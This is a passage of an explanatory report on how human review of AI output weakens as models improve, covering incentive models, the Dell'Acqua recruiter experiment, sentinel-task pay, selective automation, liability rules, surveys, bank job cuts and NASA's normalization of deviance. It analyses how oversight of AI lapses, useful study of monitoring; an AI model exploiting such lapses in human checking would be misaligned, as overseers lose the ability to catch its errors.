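Checking a machine rarely also makes it harder to notice when it has become less reliable. For the last 20 minutes of the flight simulation, the researchers switched off the monitoring software, so it missed all 16 malfunctions in each block. The people who were used to constant reliability started catching more of them but never reached the level of the other group. A reviewer faces a similar problem if an update makes an AI model worse at certain cases. Light checking may have suited the old error rate, but the fewer files the reviewer reads, the longer it will take to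 notice that the rate has changed.

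## Why paying for careful review costs more as the model improves

As a model improves, reviewers who read carefully find fewer errors, so even an alert reviewer who knows the model's exact error rate may decide careful reading isn't worth the effort. An employer who rewards accurate work then has to offer a larger reward to get the same care.

### How a better AI weakens the motive to work

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that uses both an employee and an AI to choose among projects. The AI has probability E of identifying the best project for the firm, at no extra cost. The employee has probability e of learning what the projects are worth, and raising e takes effort. The employee and the firm prefer different projects, but each gains something from the other's preferred project.

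Suppose the AI decides whenever it has an answer, so the employee's work matters only in the remaining 1 − E of cases. In a simple version of the theory, effort e reduces the employee's payoff by e²/2, and their favorite project is worth 1 to them. The employee then chooses e = 1 − E. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, the employee's effort is only 0.1.

This response can leave the firm worse off. Suppose the firm gets 100 from its own favorite project and 80 from the employee's favorite. Without an AI, the employee works at full effort and the firm gets 80. With an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time, the firm gets about 69. The firm does better than it did without an AI only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. At 90%, the firm gets about 91.

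Athey and colleagues concluded that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI than the best one available to it. However, a better AI always helps if the employee's interests differ enough from the firm's, or if the employee's effort depends only weakly on the AI's quality. They also considered an "antagonistic" AI, which the firm deliberately biases toward choices the employee dislikes so that the employee works harder to avoid relying on it.

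The AI in this theory gives no output when it has no answer, but a model that assesses insurance claims usually gives an answer anyway, and the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it.

### When a more precise AI leads to worse decisions

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled how someone screening job candidates decides whether to check an AI's scores. The AI scores each candidate between 0 and 1, and scores near either end are the most trustworthy. The screener can follow the score or pay a cost C to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. A rational screener investigates only when the chance that the score is misleading is greater than C.

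The table applies his formulas to a case in which half the candidates are good and an investigation costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the screener investigates | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 65% | 89% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 45% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 20% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 2% | 0.4% |

Joint accuracy follows a U-shaped curve as the AI improves. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because the screener investigates everyone, and when the AI never errs. In between, the screener trusts some misleading scores. With these numbers, improving the AI increases wrong decisions until it is right about 80% of the time, then reduces them. Dell'Acqua assumed for simplicity that an investigation always reveals the truth. If investigations sometimes failed, he noted, the curve would look more like a J, and accuracy would be higher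 with a very good AI than with a diligent person and no AI.

The screener's choice is sensible. An AI that is 80% accurate saves the screener 55% of the investigations compared with a useless AI. That saving is worth 11% of the value of a correct decision per candidate, while the extra mistakes lose 4.4%. The choice becomes harmful when a mistake hurts the firm or the candidate much more than it hurts the screener, which is common when the screener is an employee.

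### The experiment with recruiters

To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform, at an average of about $40 an hour. Each reviewed 44 résumés and decided which candidates to interview for a job that required strong mathematics. He built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's mathematics score and could tell whether a decision was right. Recruiters could also earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

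He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, or perfect predictions. Recruiters with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. They assessed the first four résumés without it and the next eight with it, and received feedback on all 12. The results come from the other 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

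| Group | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Bad AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Good AI | 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect predictions | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters spent much longer on each résumé with the bad AI than with the good AI, and the difference is statistically clear. But those with the good AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the main change was that the bad AI made people work harder. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of a résumé did not differ significantly between the two groups.

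The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the bad AI were one percentage point more accurate than those with the good one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence into a ten-point scale. Recruiters with the bad AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that scale (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after he controlled for experience and initial accuracy). Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the bad AI's benefit.

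Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew a different lesson from the same figures. The good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time because they overruled it too often. They would have done better by accepting all its answers. In his view, firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

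Collins also doubted that the accuracy result would replicate, though he was more optimistic about the results for time and effort. The instructions differed in wording as well as percentages. Recruiters with the good AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have mattered more than the ten-point difference in accuracy. The experiment is also a poor argument for buying a worse AI, since the good AI working alone was more accurate than the recruiters in either group.

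### The contracting paradox

A firm can try to pay its reviewers to put in more effort. In research summarized by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm may respond by delaying the better AI, trusting it completely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when a careful reviewer and a good AI together would produce the best results.

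Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their theory, the AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability q(e). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, so its accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer sees whether answers are correct but not how hard the reviewer worked.

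In their simplest case, q(e) = e and effort costs the reviewer e²/2. Measured in dollars, full effort on a file costs the reviewer the equivalent of 50 cents, and half effort costs 12.5 cents. If the employer pays a reward R for each correct answer, the reviewer chooses e to maximize

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

An extra unit of effort raises expected pay by pR and costs e, so the reviewer stops adding effort when e = pR. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer must set R at 0.5 ÷ p.

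| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer needed for effort of 0.5 | Expected pay per file at that effort | Expected pay per file for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $9.75 | $9.50 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 |

The reviewer earns nearly all of this money for answers that the AI would have got right anyway. In each row, working at half effort earns only 25 cents more per file than doing nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in investment work, where a better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks and so raises the pay that workers can extract.

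Yin and colleagues proved that the problem doesn't depend on these particular formulas. If pay is linear in the number of correct answers, and reviewers care only about average pay and effort, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Ordinary spot checks don't help, because the AI gets most of the checked files right too. More elaborate rules, such as a bonus for reaching a target accuracy, still require pay to grow without limit as p approaches zero.

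For those elaborate rules, however, the proven minimum growth is much slower, in proportion to log(1/p). When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/p grows 50-fold but log(1/p) only a little more than doubles. The proof also assumes that a single pay rule must work at every error rate, whereas an employer can rewrite the rule after each upgrade. At an error rate of 1%, for example, paying about $82 for each error-free batch of 100 files would also produce effort of 0.5, at an average cost of only 50 cents a file. At 0.1%, paying about $824 for each error-free batch of 1,000 would do the same. But the employer would have to know that every file in the batch was right, and finding that out could require a second round of careful review.

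The theory also assumes that pay cannot be negative. If the employer could instead pay a flat 40 cents a file and fine the reviewer $50 for each error that escapes, then with a 1% error rate the reviewer would again choose effort of 0.5 and expect to lose 25 cents a file in fines. This contract would be far cheaper than $49.75, but one missed error would cost the reviewer the pay for 125 files, and few people would accept those terms. The threat of losing a job or a professional license works somewhat like a fine, so the paradox is probably less severe for a doctor than for a freelancer who labels data.

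### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose making the reviewer's pay independent of the AI's natural error rate. The employer turns a small share ρ of the files into sentinel tasks by forcing the AI to give a wrong answer, and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. The reviewer has to choose how hard to work before finding out which files these are.

The reviewer's expected bonus per file is ρbe and effort still costs e²/2, so the reviewer chooses e = ρb, which does not depend on the AI's error rate p. If 5% of files are sentinel tasks and the bonus is $10, effort is 0.5 and the expected bonus is 25 cents a file, whether the AI errs in 5% of the other files or 0.1%. The employer also has to prepare the wrong answers and pay any basic wage, but neither cost has to rise as the AI improves.

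Companies that buy labeled data already use test items with known answers to set pay, but a test item makes the reviewer work only if the AI gets it wrong. When an employer cannot control the AI's output, Yin and colleagues suggest selecting cases the AI is known to get wrong. These cases may be unusual, so the reviewer would see a less representative mix of work.

Sentinel tasks make it affordable to pay reviewers for effort, but the cost of catching each real error still rises as the model improves. In this example, the bonuses for 10,000 files total $2,500. That is roughly $50 per real error caught if the AI's error rate is 1%, and roughly $500 if it is 0.1%. An employer may still be right to buy less review after an upgrade, depending on how much harm each error does.

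Yin and colleagues tested their approach with data from an election survey and a study of proteins. They estimated that combining sentinel tasks with a careful choice of which cases to send to people could cut the budget by about 80% for the survey and about 70% for the protein study, with the same statistical precision. But they simulated the reviewers, who responded to bonuses exactly as the theory requires, so the results are not evidence that real people would respond the same way.

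### How far real reviewers fit the theory

Dell'Acqua's recruiters kept working even when their effort added almost nothing. Those with perfect predictions read in their instructions that the AI was right more than 99% of the time, yet they spent nearly 19 seconds on each résumé, only slightly less than recruiters with no AI. They were earning an hourly wage for about an hour's work and may have felt obliged to do it properly.

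A reviewer's conscience can protect against the paradox, depending on what the reviewer cares about. If a reviewer takes pride in reading files properly, and this is worth m dollars per file at full effort, the reviewer chooses e = pR + m, so effort never falls below m however good the AI becomes. If the satisfaction instead comes from catching real errors, each worth h dollars, effort is p(R + h), which still shrinks toward zero as errors disappear. A reviewer who wants to protect customers could therefore relax as much as one who cares only about money, unless the harm from each error is large.

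The theory also assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate. At a reward of $50, a reviewer who believes the AI errs in 1% of files chooses effort of 0.5, and one who believes it errs in 0.2% chooses 0.1, even if they use the same AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misperceptions affect workers' effort and so determine whether a more capable AI improves joint results. Reviewers who have not noticed an upgrade may keep working hard for a while, and those who believe an exaggerated announcement may relax more than the improvement justifies. In Dell'Acqua's theory, underrating the AI makes decisions more accurate, but only because he assumed that checking always reveals the right answer, whereas the recruiters he studied often overruled good advice and were wrong.

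Sentinel pay makes beliefs about the AI less important because effort depends on the rate of sentinel tasks, which the employer can announce. But the scheme relies on reviewers being unable to recognize the planted errors. If they could spot half of the sentinel tasks at a glance, they would collect those bonuses with almost no effort, and only about 2.6% of the remaining files would be sentinel tasks. At a bonus of $10, effort on the remaining files would fall from 0.5 to about 0.26. If reviewers could recognize every planted error, they would have no financial reason to read anything else.

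Planted errors also need to resemble the AI's real ones. If an employer plants errors only by changing figures in summaries, reviewers will learn to compare figures and may miss a summary that leaves out an important document. The theory uses the same catch probability, q(e), for planted and natural errors, so it doesn't account for this difficulty.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

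Instead of paying people to check everything, an organization can send them only the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested this selective automation on fact-checking. The researchers recruited 1,501 people online and asked each to judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another $20. For every statement, they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

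People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50%. Part of this difference may be because statements the AI is certain about are also easier for people. Still, the researchers concluded from further tests that accurate AI information reduced effort, although this had only a small effect on the quality of people's own information.

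When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, which is better than chance. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than if they had followed it. The main reason was overconfidence in their own knowledge, not distrust of the AI. Lower effort was therefore not the only cause of poor joint results, and paying people to work harder might not have fixed them.

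Across all statements, people who saw the AI's estimates were right 73.5% of the time, hardly better than the AI alone at 73.3%. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that accuracy would rise to 75.1% if the AI decided the statements outside the 33–69% range and people decided the rest with its help. They tested this policy and four others in a second experiment with new participants. Accuracy under each policy was within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction, and this policy did best. Hiding the AI's estimates on the statements people decided made no detectable difference.

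These findings count against using a worse AI to keep people alert. Athey and colleagues showed that this could work in theory, and Dell'Acqua reported some evidence for it. But in the fact-checking experiment, the direct benefit of more precise information from the AI outweighed the loss from reduced effort, so withholding the information or making it less precise would have lowered accuracy.

Selective automation also makes careful review cheaper. Suppose an AI errs in 100 of 10,000 files, and 80 of those errors are in the 1,000 files where its confidence is lowest. The error rate in that group is 8%, so the reward needed for effort of 0.5 falls from $50 to $6.25 per correct answer. Reviewers would catch 40 errors in 1,000 files, compared with 50 if they worked equally hard on all 10,000. A reward of about $9.40 would raise effort to 0.75 and the number of errors caught to 60. The Wharton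 AI & Analytics Initiative's summary similarly advises that an AI is easier to oversee if it is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

As the AI improves, fewer cases may need a person. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They combined the new model's estimates with their earlier findings on people's accuracy, without running a new experiment. The best policy still sent a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

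Their calculation treats every mistake as equally costly. An insurer might want a person to read a claim worth $500,000 even if the AI is 95% sure of its answer. The approach also needs confidence scores that match how often the AI is right. The researchers could check this because they knew which statements were true. An office that lets the AI handle the cases it is confident about has to keep rechecking a sample of them, because otherwise no reviewer will see the 20 errors in the other 9,000 files.

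## How an organization decides how much checking to buy

Even if reviewers work exactly as carefully as their employer wants, the employer must decide how much of their time to buy. A manager who treats checking as a purchase buys another minute per case only if that minute prevents more damage than it costs. A better model makes fewer errors, so an extra minute of checking prevents less damage and the manager buys fewer minutes.

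### A formula for the review budget

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result, and its figures don't come from any real firm. Suppose an AI model errs in a share p of cases. Reviewers spend e minutes on each case, at a cost of w per minute, and miss a share m(e) of the errors, so the catch rate is 1 − m(e). Each escaped error costs the firm L. The firm chooses e to minimize its expected cost per case:

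pLm(e) + we

It keeps adding minutes until the damage that one more would prevent, −pLm′(e), is worth only w.

Now suppose that every extra minute finds the same proportion of the errors still in the file, so that m(e) = exp(−ke). If k is 0.5, reviewers miss 61% of errors after one minute and 37% after two. The firm's best choice then satisfies pLk × exp(−ke) = w, which rearranges to

p × m(e) = w ÷ (kL)

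The left side is the rate of escaped errors, and the right side doesn't contain p, so as long as the firm checks at all, it lets the same share of cases go wrong however good its model is. The table uses L = $1,000, w = $1 and k = 0.5.

| Model's error rate | Minutes of checking per case | Catch rate | Escaped errors | Damage plus checking, per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 | 96% | 0.2% | $8.44 |
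| 1% | 3.2 | 80% | 0.2% | $5.22 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0% | 0.2% | $2.00 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 0.1% | $1.00 |

Each halving of the error rate removes about 1.4 minutes of checking. If the firm had kept checking for 6.4 minutes when the error rate fell from 5% to 1%, escaped errors would have dropped to 0.04%. Instead, they stay at 0.2%, so the offset is 100%. The firm still has a good reason to cut back, because the extra 3.2 minutes would cost $3.22 a case and prevent only $1.60 of damage. Escaped errors start to fall only when the model's error rate drops below 0.2%, because by then the firm has already stopped checking.

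Accuracy and checking are substitutes if greater accuracy lowers the value of another minute of checking, and complements if it raises that value. If q = 1 − p is the model's accuracy and B(q, e) is the expected damage that accuracy and checking prevent together, the value of another minute is ∂B/∂e = −(1 − q)Lm′(e). The derivative of this value with respect to q is ∂²B/∂q∂e = Lm′(e), which is always negative, so accuracy and checking are substitutes in this model.

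That conclusion depends on m(e) staying the same after an upgrade. If the new model also made its errors easier to find, the two could become complements. But the remaining errors may be harder to find. Suppose k falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. If reviewers still spent 6.4 minutes on each case, 0.2% of cases would go wrong, as before the upgrade. But the firm's cheapest choice is now 3.7 minutes per case, which doubles escaped errors to 0.4%.

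### Why the shape of the catch rate matters

The offset of exactly 100% comes from assuming that each minute finds a constant proportion of the remaining errors. For other assumptions, let r(e) = −m′(e) ÷ m(e), the proportional rate at which extra time reduces missed errors. The firm's best choice then satisfies

p × m(e) = w ÷ (L × r(e))

When the model improves, the firm cuts e. Escaped errors then fall if r is higher in a shorter review and rise if r is lower. Because r is the slope of log m(e) with its sign reversed, the reduced checking offsets part of the model's improvement if log m(e) is convex, all of it if log m(e) is a straight line, and more than 100% of it if log m(e) is concave. The next table keeps the same prices and compares three formulas for m(e) when the model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%.

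| Share of errors missed, m(e) | Shape of log m(e) | Minutes of checking | Escaped errors | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ (1 + e) | Convex | 6.1 → 2.2 | 0.71% → 0.32% | 31% |
| exp(−e/2) | Straight | 6.4 → 3.2 | 0.20% → 0.20% | 100% |
| (1 − e/10)², up to 10 minutes | Concave | 9.0 → 5.0 | 0.05% → 0.25% | 600% |

The convex shape is likely when some errors are much easier to find than others. A reviewer spots an impossible date within seconds and spends the remaining time looking for harder mistakes, so cutting the last few minutes means missing only a few more errors. A concave shape is more likely when reviewers must understand a file before they can find many of its errors.

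A firm can also drop review suddenly because reviewers must read a claim before they can find errors in it. Suppose reading takes three minutes, after which reviewers find errors at the original rate, with k = 0.5. When the model's error rate is 0.8%, review is still slightly cheaper than no review, and errors escape in 0.2% of cases. With a slightly better model, whose error rate is 0.7%, no review is cheaper. The firm stops checking, and escaped errors more than triple to 0.7% of cases.

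These results assume that every minute of checking costs the same. A small office can't hire a third of a reviewer, so its checking may stay the same after one upgrade and fall sharply after the next.

### When customers bear part of the loss

If the firm bears the full cost of every escaped error, a better model can't raise the total cost of errors and checking. The firm could always keep checking as before and have fewer errors, so it will reduce checking only if it saves more on review than it loses in damage. This holds even in the concave case, where escaped errors rise fivefold.

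The guarantee no longer holds if the firm bears only part of the loss. If it pays a quarter of each $1,000 loss and its customers bear the rest, it budgets for checking as if an error cost $250. With m(e) = exp(−e/2), it lets 0.8% of cases go wrong instead of 0.2%, and customers lose $6 per case on average. When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the firm saves $3.22 per case on checking, but customers still lose $6. Customers gain only if competition forces the firm to lower its prices.

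With the concave formula, customers can lose more than the firm gains. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 2%:

| Per case | 5% error rate | 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of checking | 6 | 0 |
| Escaped errors | 0.8% | 2% |
| Firm's cost, including checking | $8 | $5 |
| Customers' losses | $6 | $15 |
| Total | $14 | $20 |

The firm's decision was sensible and saved it $3 a case, but the combined cost to the firm and everyone else is $6 a case higher than with the worse model.

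### How liability changes the incentive to check

Courts and lawmakers influence how much of the loss a firm bears. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, analyze a manufacturer that sells an AI and a user who relies on it for decisions that can hurt a third party. For example, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and a doctor can then make an effort to judge whether the patient would benefit from aggressive treatment. If the AI wrongly predicts cancer, this effort may still prevent the treatment. The law makes the user pay a share α of any damage and the manufacturer the rest.

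The user weighs effort against only their own share of the damage, α, so they make too little effort if α is below 1 and none if it is 0. For any α above zero, a more accurate AI reduces effort because a wrong prediction is less likely. Obidzinski and Oytana call the AI's prediction and the user's judgment complementary because they provide information about different things. In the sense used here they are substitutes, since greater accuracy lowers the value of the user's effort.

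If users know how accurate the AI is, making them pay for all the damage gives the best result. They have the right incentive to make an effort, and they will pay more for an AI that makes fewer costly mistakes, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive to improve the AI. This doesn't work when users overestimate the AI's accuracy, because they make too little effort even when they are fully liable.

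Obidzinski and Oytana note that this bias tends to matter more with a very reliable AI. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its user believes 90.5%, the user underestimates the risk of error by only 5%, but if it is right 99% of the time and the user believes 99.5%, the underestimate is half. In the budget formula with m(e) = exp(−e/2), a firm that believes its error rate is half the true rate has twice as many escaped errors as it planned, provided it still does some checking.

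Making the manufacturer pay for more of the harm gives users less reason to check the AI's output. But if careless users expose the manufacturer to lawsuits, it may prefer to sell a less accurate AI so that users keep checking. The overall effect on checking can go either way. In an earlier version of the theory, *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) found that users make no effort at all if the manufacturer pays for all the harm. They proposed sharing liability, or making the manufacturer pay only if its AI fell below a required level of quality. The 2025 version is more cautious about a quality standard, because courts may struggle to decide what it should be and whether a manufacturer met it.

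A related model concerns attention to an AI that works alone most of the time, such as a partially self-driving car. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, assume that the more situations the AI can handle, the less attentive the user is when they have to step in. Their introductory example uses invented numbers:

| AI's autonomy | Chance the user must step in | Harm if they do | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
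|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 12 | 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 6 | 39 |

The total also includes the cost of developing the AI and the user's effort in stepping in. Expected harm rises from 10 to 12 with the low-autonomy AI, because harm per intervention doubles while interventions fall by only 40%. Society is still better off, because users save so much effort. In general, greater autonomy reduces expected harm only if interventions fall proportionally faster than the harm in each one rises. For most of their analysis, Obidzinski and Oytana assume that interventions do fall fast enough, but they think this may not be true when the user's decision is complex.

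In the same example, a manufacturer selling to everyone would earn 11 from the low-autonomy AI and 7 from the high-autonomy AI if it paid for none of the harm. If it paid for all of the harm, it would lose 1 on the low-autonomy AI and earn 1 on the high-autonomy AI. Liability therefore pushes the manufacturer toward the better, high-autonomy AI. But liability also makes it more profitable to charge a higher price that excludes the quarter of users who don't realize how inattentive they are.

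Users who can choose how attentive to be are more attentive when they bear more of the harm, but this effect weakens as the AI becomes more autonomous. A law that makes users liable may therefore do less to keep them attentive after an upgrade. This result depends on how the burden of attention rises. In the budget formula with m(e) = exp(−e/2), doubling the firm's share of the loss adds about 1.4 minutes of checking at any error rate, as long as the firm was already checking.

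In all three papers, the manufacturer and the user together pay for every loss from the AI's use. In practice, a customer who never discovers an error can't claim for it, so both may bear too little of the loss. The law is also changing. The 2025 paper reports that the European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to cover software, but withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025. The models differ on whether stronger claims against manufacturers would improve AI. In the 2024 paper, a manufacturer that sells to everyone responds by making its AI more autonomous, but in the 2025 paper it may make its AI less accurate.

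### How much AI output organizations review

Organizations differ widely in how much AI output they check. McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024 for *The state of AI*. Among those whose organizations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said employees checked 20% or less.

People in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to report that employees reviewed everything. The budget formula predicts this if their mistakes cost more, though professional rules or nervous clients could also explain it. The survey measured review only once, so it can't show whether anyone had cut back after getting a better model.

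Other answers suggest that some organizations were adding safeguards. Respondents were more likely than in early 2024 to say their organizations were actively managing the risk of inaccurate output, and 13% said theirs had hired AI compliance specialists. Both answers are evidence against the idea that better models were causing a general retreat from oversight. But companies were also using AI more widely, so total spending on oversight could have risen while checking per case fell.

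McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's total employment in the coming year, up from 32% a year earlier. But the share reporting a decline over the past year was about half the share that had predicted one. These figures cover all employees, so they don't show what happened to the teams that check AI output.

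The companies that profit most from AI still seem to use human checks. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that McKinsey's "high performers" build human validation into their AI processes more often than other companies do. This group, about 6% of respondents, attributes at least 5% of operating profit to AI. Checking may contribute to their success, but they may also check more because they use AI for riskier work, or they may simply be better managed.

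Surveys of individuals provide even less information about budgets. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* describes a survey of personal habits by the consulting firm EY, covering more than 15,000 people in 15 countries. In a 2026 survey of American adults reported by HR Dive, only 17% considered workplace AI reliable without human oversight, and nearly two-thirds expected human review to increase. Neither survey recorded what employers spent on review, and none of these surveys, including McKinsey's, tracked an organization's oversight spending through a model upgrade.

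### Job cuts and reversals

News reports about AI and jobs mostly concern production staff, who do the work that the AI takes over, such as answering customers' calls. A company can replace them without cutting the team that checks the AI. It may need more checkers, because the AI handles more cases.

The best-documented reversal of AI-driven job cuts is at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank said in July 2025 it would cut 90 roles, including 45 in customer service that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot. According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff disagreed, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that calls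 were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", apologized and let the affected employees stay, iTnews reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank had misjudged how much work the bot could take over. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the 45 employees had been checking the bot's answers.

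The reversal didn't last as a general policy. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*, citing Bloomberg, reports that an outsourcing company later eliminated hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's online chat. By May 2026, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a human. The bank also cut about 120 roles in April 2026, but the union said automation had affected only six of them, according to The Business Times' *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*.

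These chat workers were production staff as well, but production staff often do some unofficial checking. An employee who takes over a conversation from a chatbot may notice that it quoted the customer the wrong fee. If the chatbot stops handing over conversations, the bank loses that check even if its official review budget stays the same.

Other companies have also rehired production staff. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) describes a Swedish fintech company, evidently Klarna, that replaced customer service staff with chatbots, then rehired some of the staff because customers still wanted access to a person. IBM cut 8,000 jobs for automation in 2023, then rehired some workers because its AI couldn't do many tasks that required empathy or subjective judgment. Both companies misjudged what AI could do in place of people, which is a different mistake from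 spending too little on checking its work.

The same article reports more relevant evidence from Robert Half, a recruitment firm. Among American and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI, almost a third later rehired for the same or a similar role. One of the most common reasons was that the AI needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The finding doesn't show that a model upgrade caused the cuts, but it suggests that some managers budgeted too little for checking and later corrected the mistake.

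A firm is more likely to correct a staffing mistake if the consequences are visible. When the Commonwealth Bank had too few people answering calls, its managers had to find others to do it, and its employees could tell the union. But a shortage of people checking an AI's decisions may cause no backlog. Cases close faster and review costs fall, so managers may mistake the shortage for a success.

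## How checks lapse through routine without anyone deciding to drop them

Checks can disappear gradually without anyone deciding to drop them. A cut to a review budget is different because somebody has to approve it, as when Uber reduced the crews of its self-driving test cars from two people to one. The best-known explanations of the gradual process come from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, the US Army officer Scott Snook and the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. They weren't writing about AI, but their explanations could also apply to people who check a model's work.

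### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings in a booster rocket joint had failed to contain hot gas. NASA had known for years that O-rings were returning from flights damaged. A presidential commission and many news reports left the public believing that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule.

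In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) reported from archival records that NASA's managers had followed every rule for launch decisions before the Challenger disaster. She also found that the engineers who objected the night before the launch had themselves recommended earlier flights despite O-ring damage.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. At NASA the departure was in the hardware. The design predicted no damage to the O-rings, so engineers treated the first damage as a sign of danger. They looked for a specific cause, which could be as small as a piece of lint, and corrected it. They also reasoned that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first one failed, so they judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again. That decision set the precedent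 for the next case, so accepting slightly worse damage meant going only a little beyond what they had already accepted.

The warnings were less clear at the time than they look now. After a repair, several shuttles would return undamaged, which suggested that the repair had worked. In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights and came back with the worst O-ring damage so far, but engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return and didn't hurry to collect temperature data. By the middle of that year, the O-rings were eroding on every flight. Engineers had begun positioning the seals in a new way that they expected to cause more erosion, so they took the damage as evidence that they understood the joint.

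NASA expected engineers to support recommendations with quantitative analysis and gave little weight to doubts without it. It would not interrupt the schedule for tests to find out why a joint was eroding if existing data showed that the joint was safe. On the eve of the Challenger launch, almost all the engineers agreed that their own case against flying was flawed and unlikely to persuade managers.

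NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia, which it lost in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank hit the wing. The design did not allow for foam to come off, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had broken away from the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights with visual evidence to check. After the biggest strike to date, in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than after earlier strikes, partly because it had done no serious harm, and NASA lost Columbia two flights later.

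The Board noted that NASA still stopped launches, sometimes for months, when it found faults that could obviously destroy a shuttle. It is also reasonable to change a standard after learning more about a risk. In the Board's view, NASA's mistake was that its engineers knew what was happening to the foam and the O-rings but never understood why, so they could not tell how much worse the damage might get under different conditions.

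### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an Air Force radar plane was responsible for controlling both flights. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook noted that almost two years of investigation produced no culprit. He attributed the accident partly to practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly departs from written procedure.

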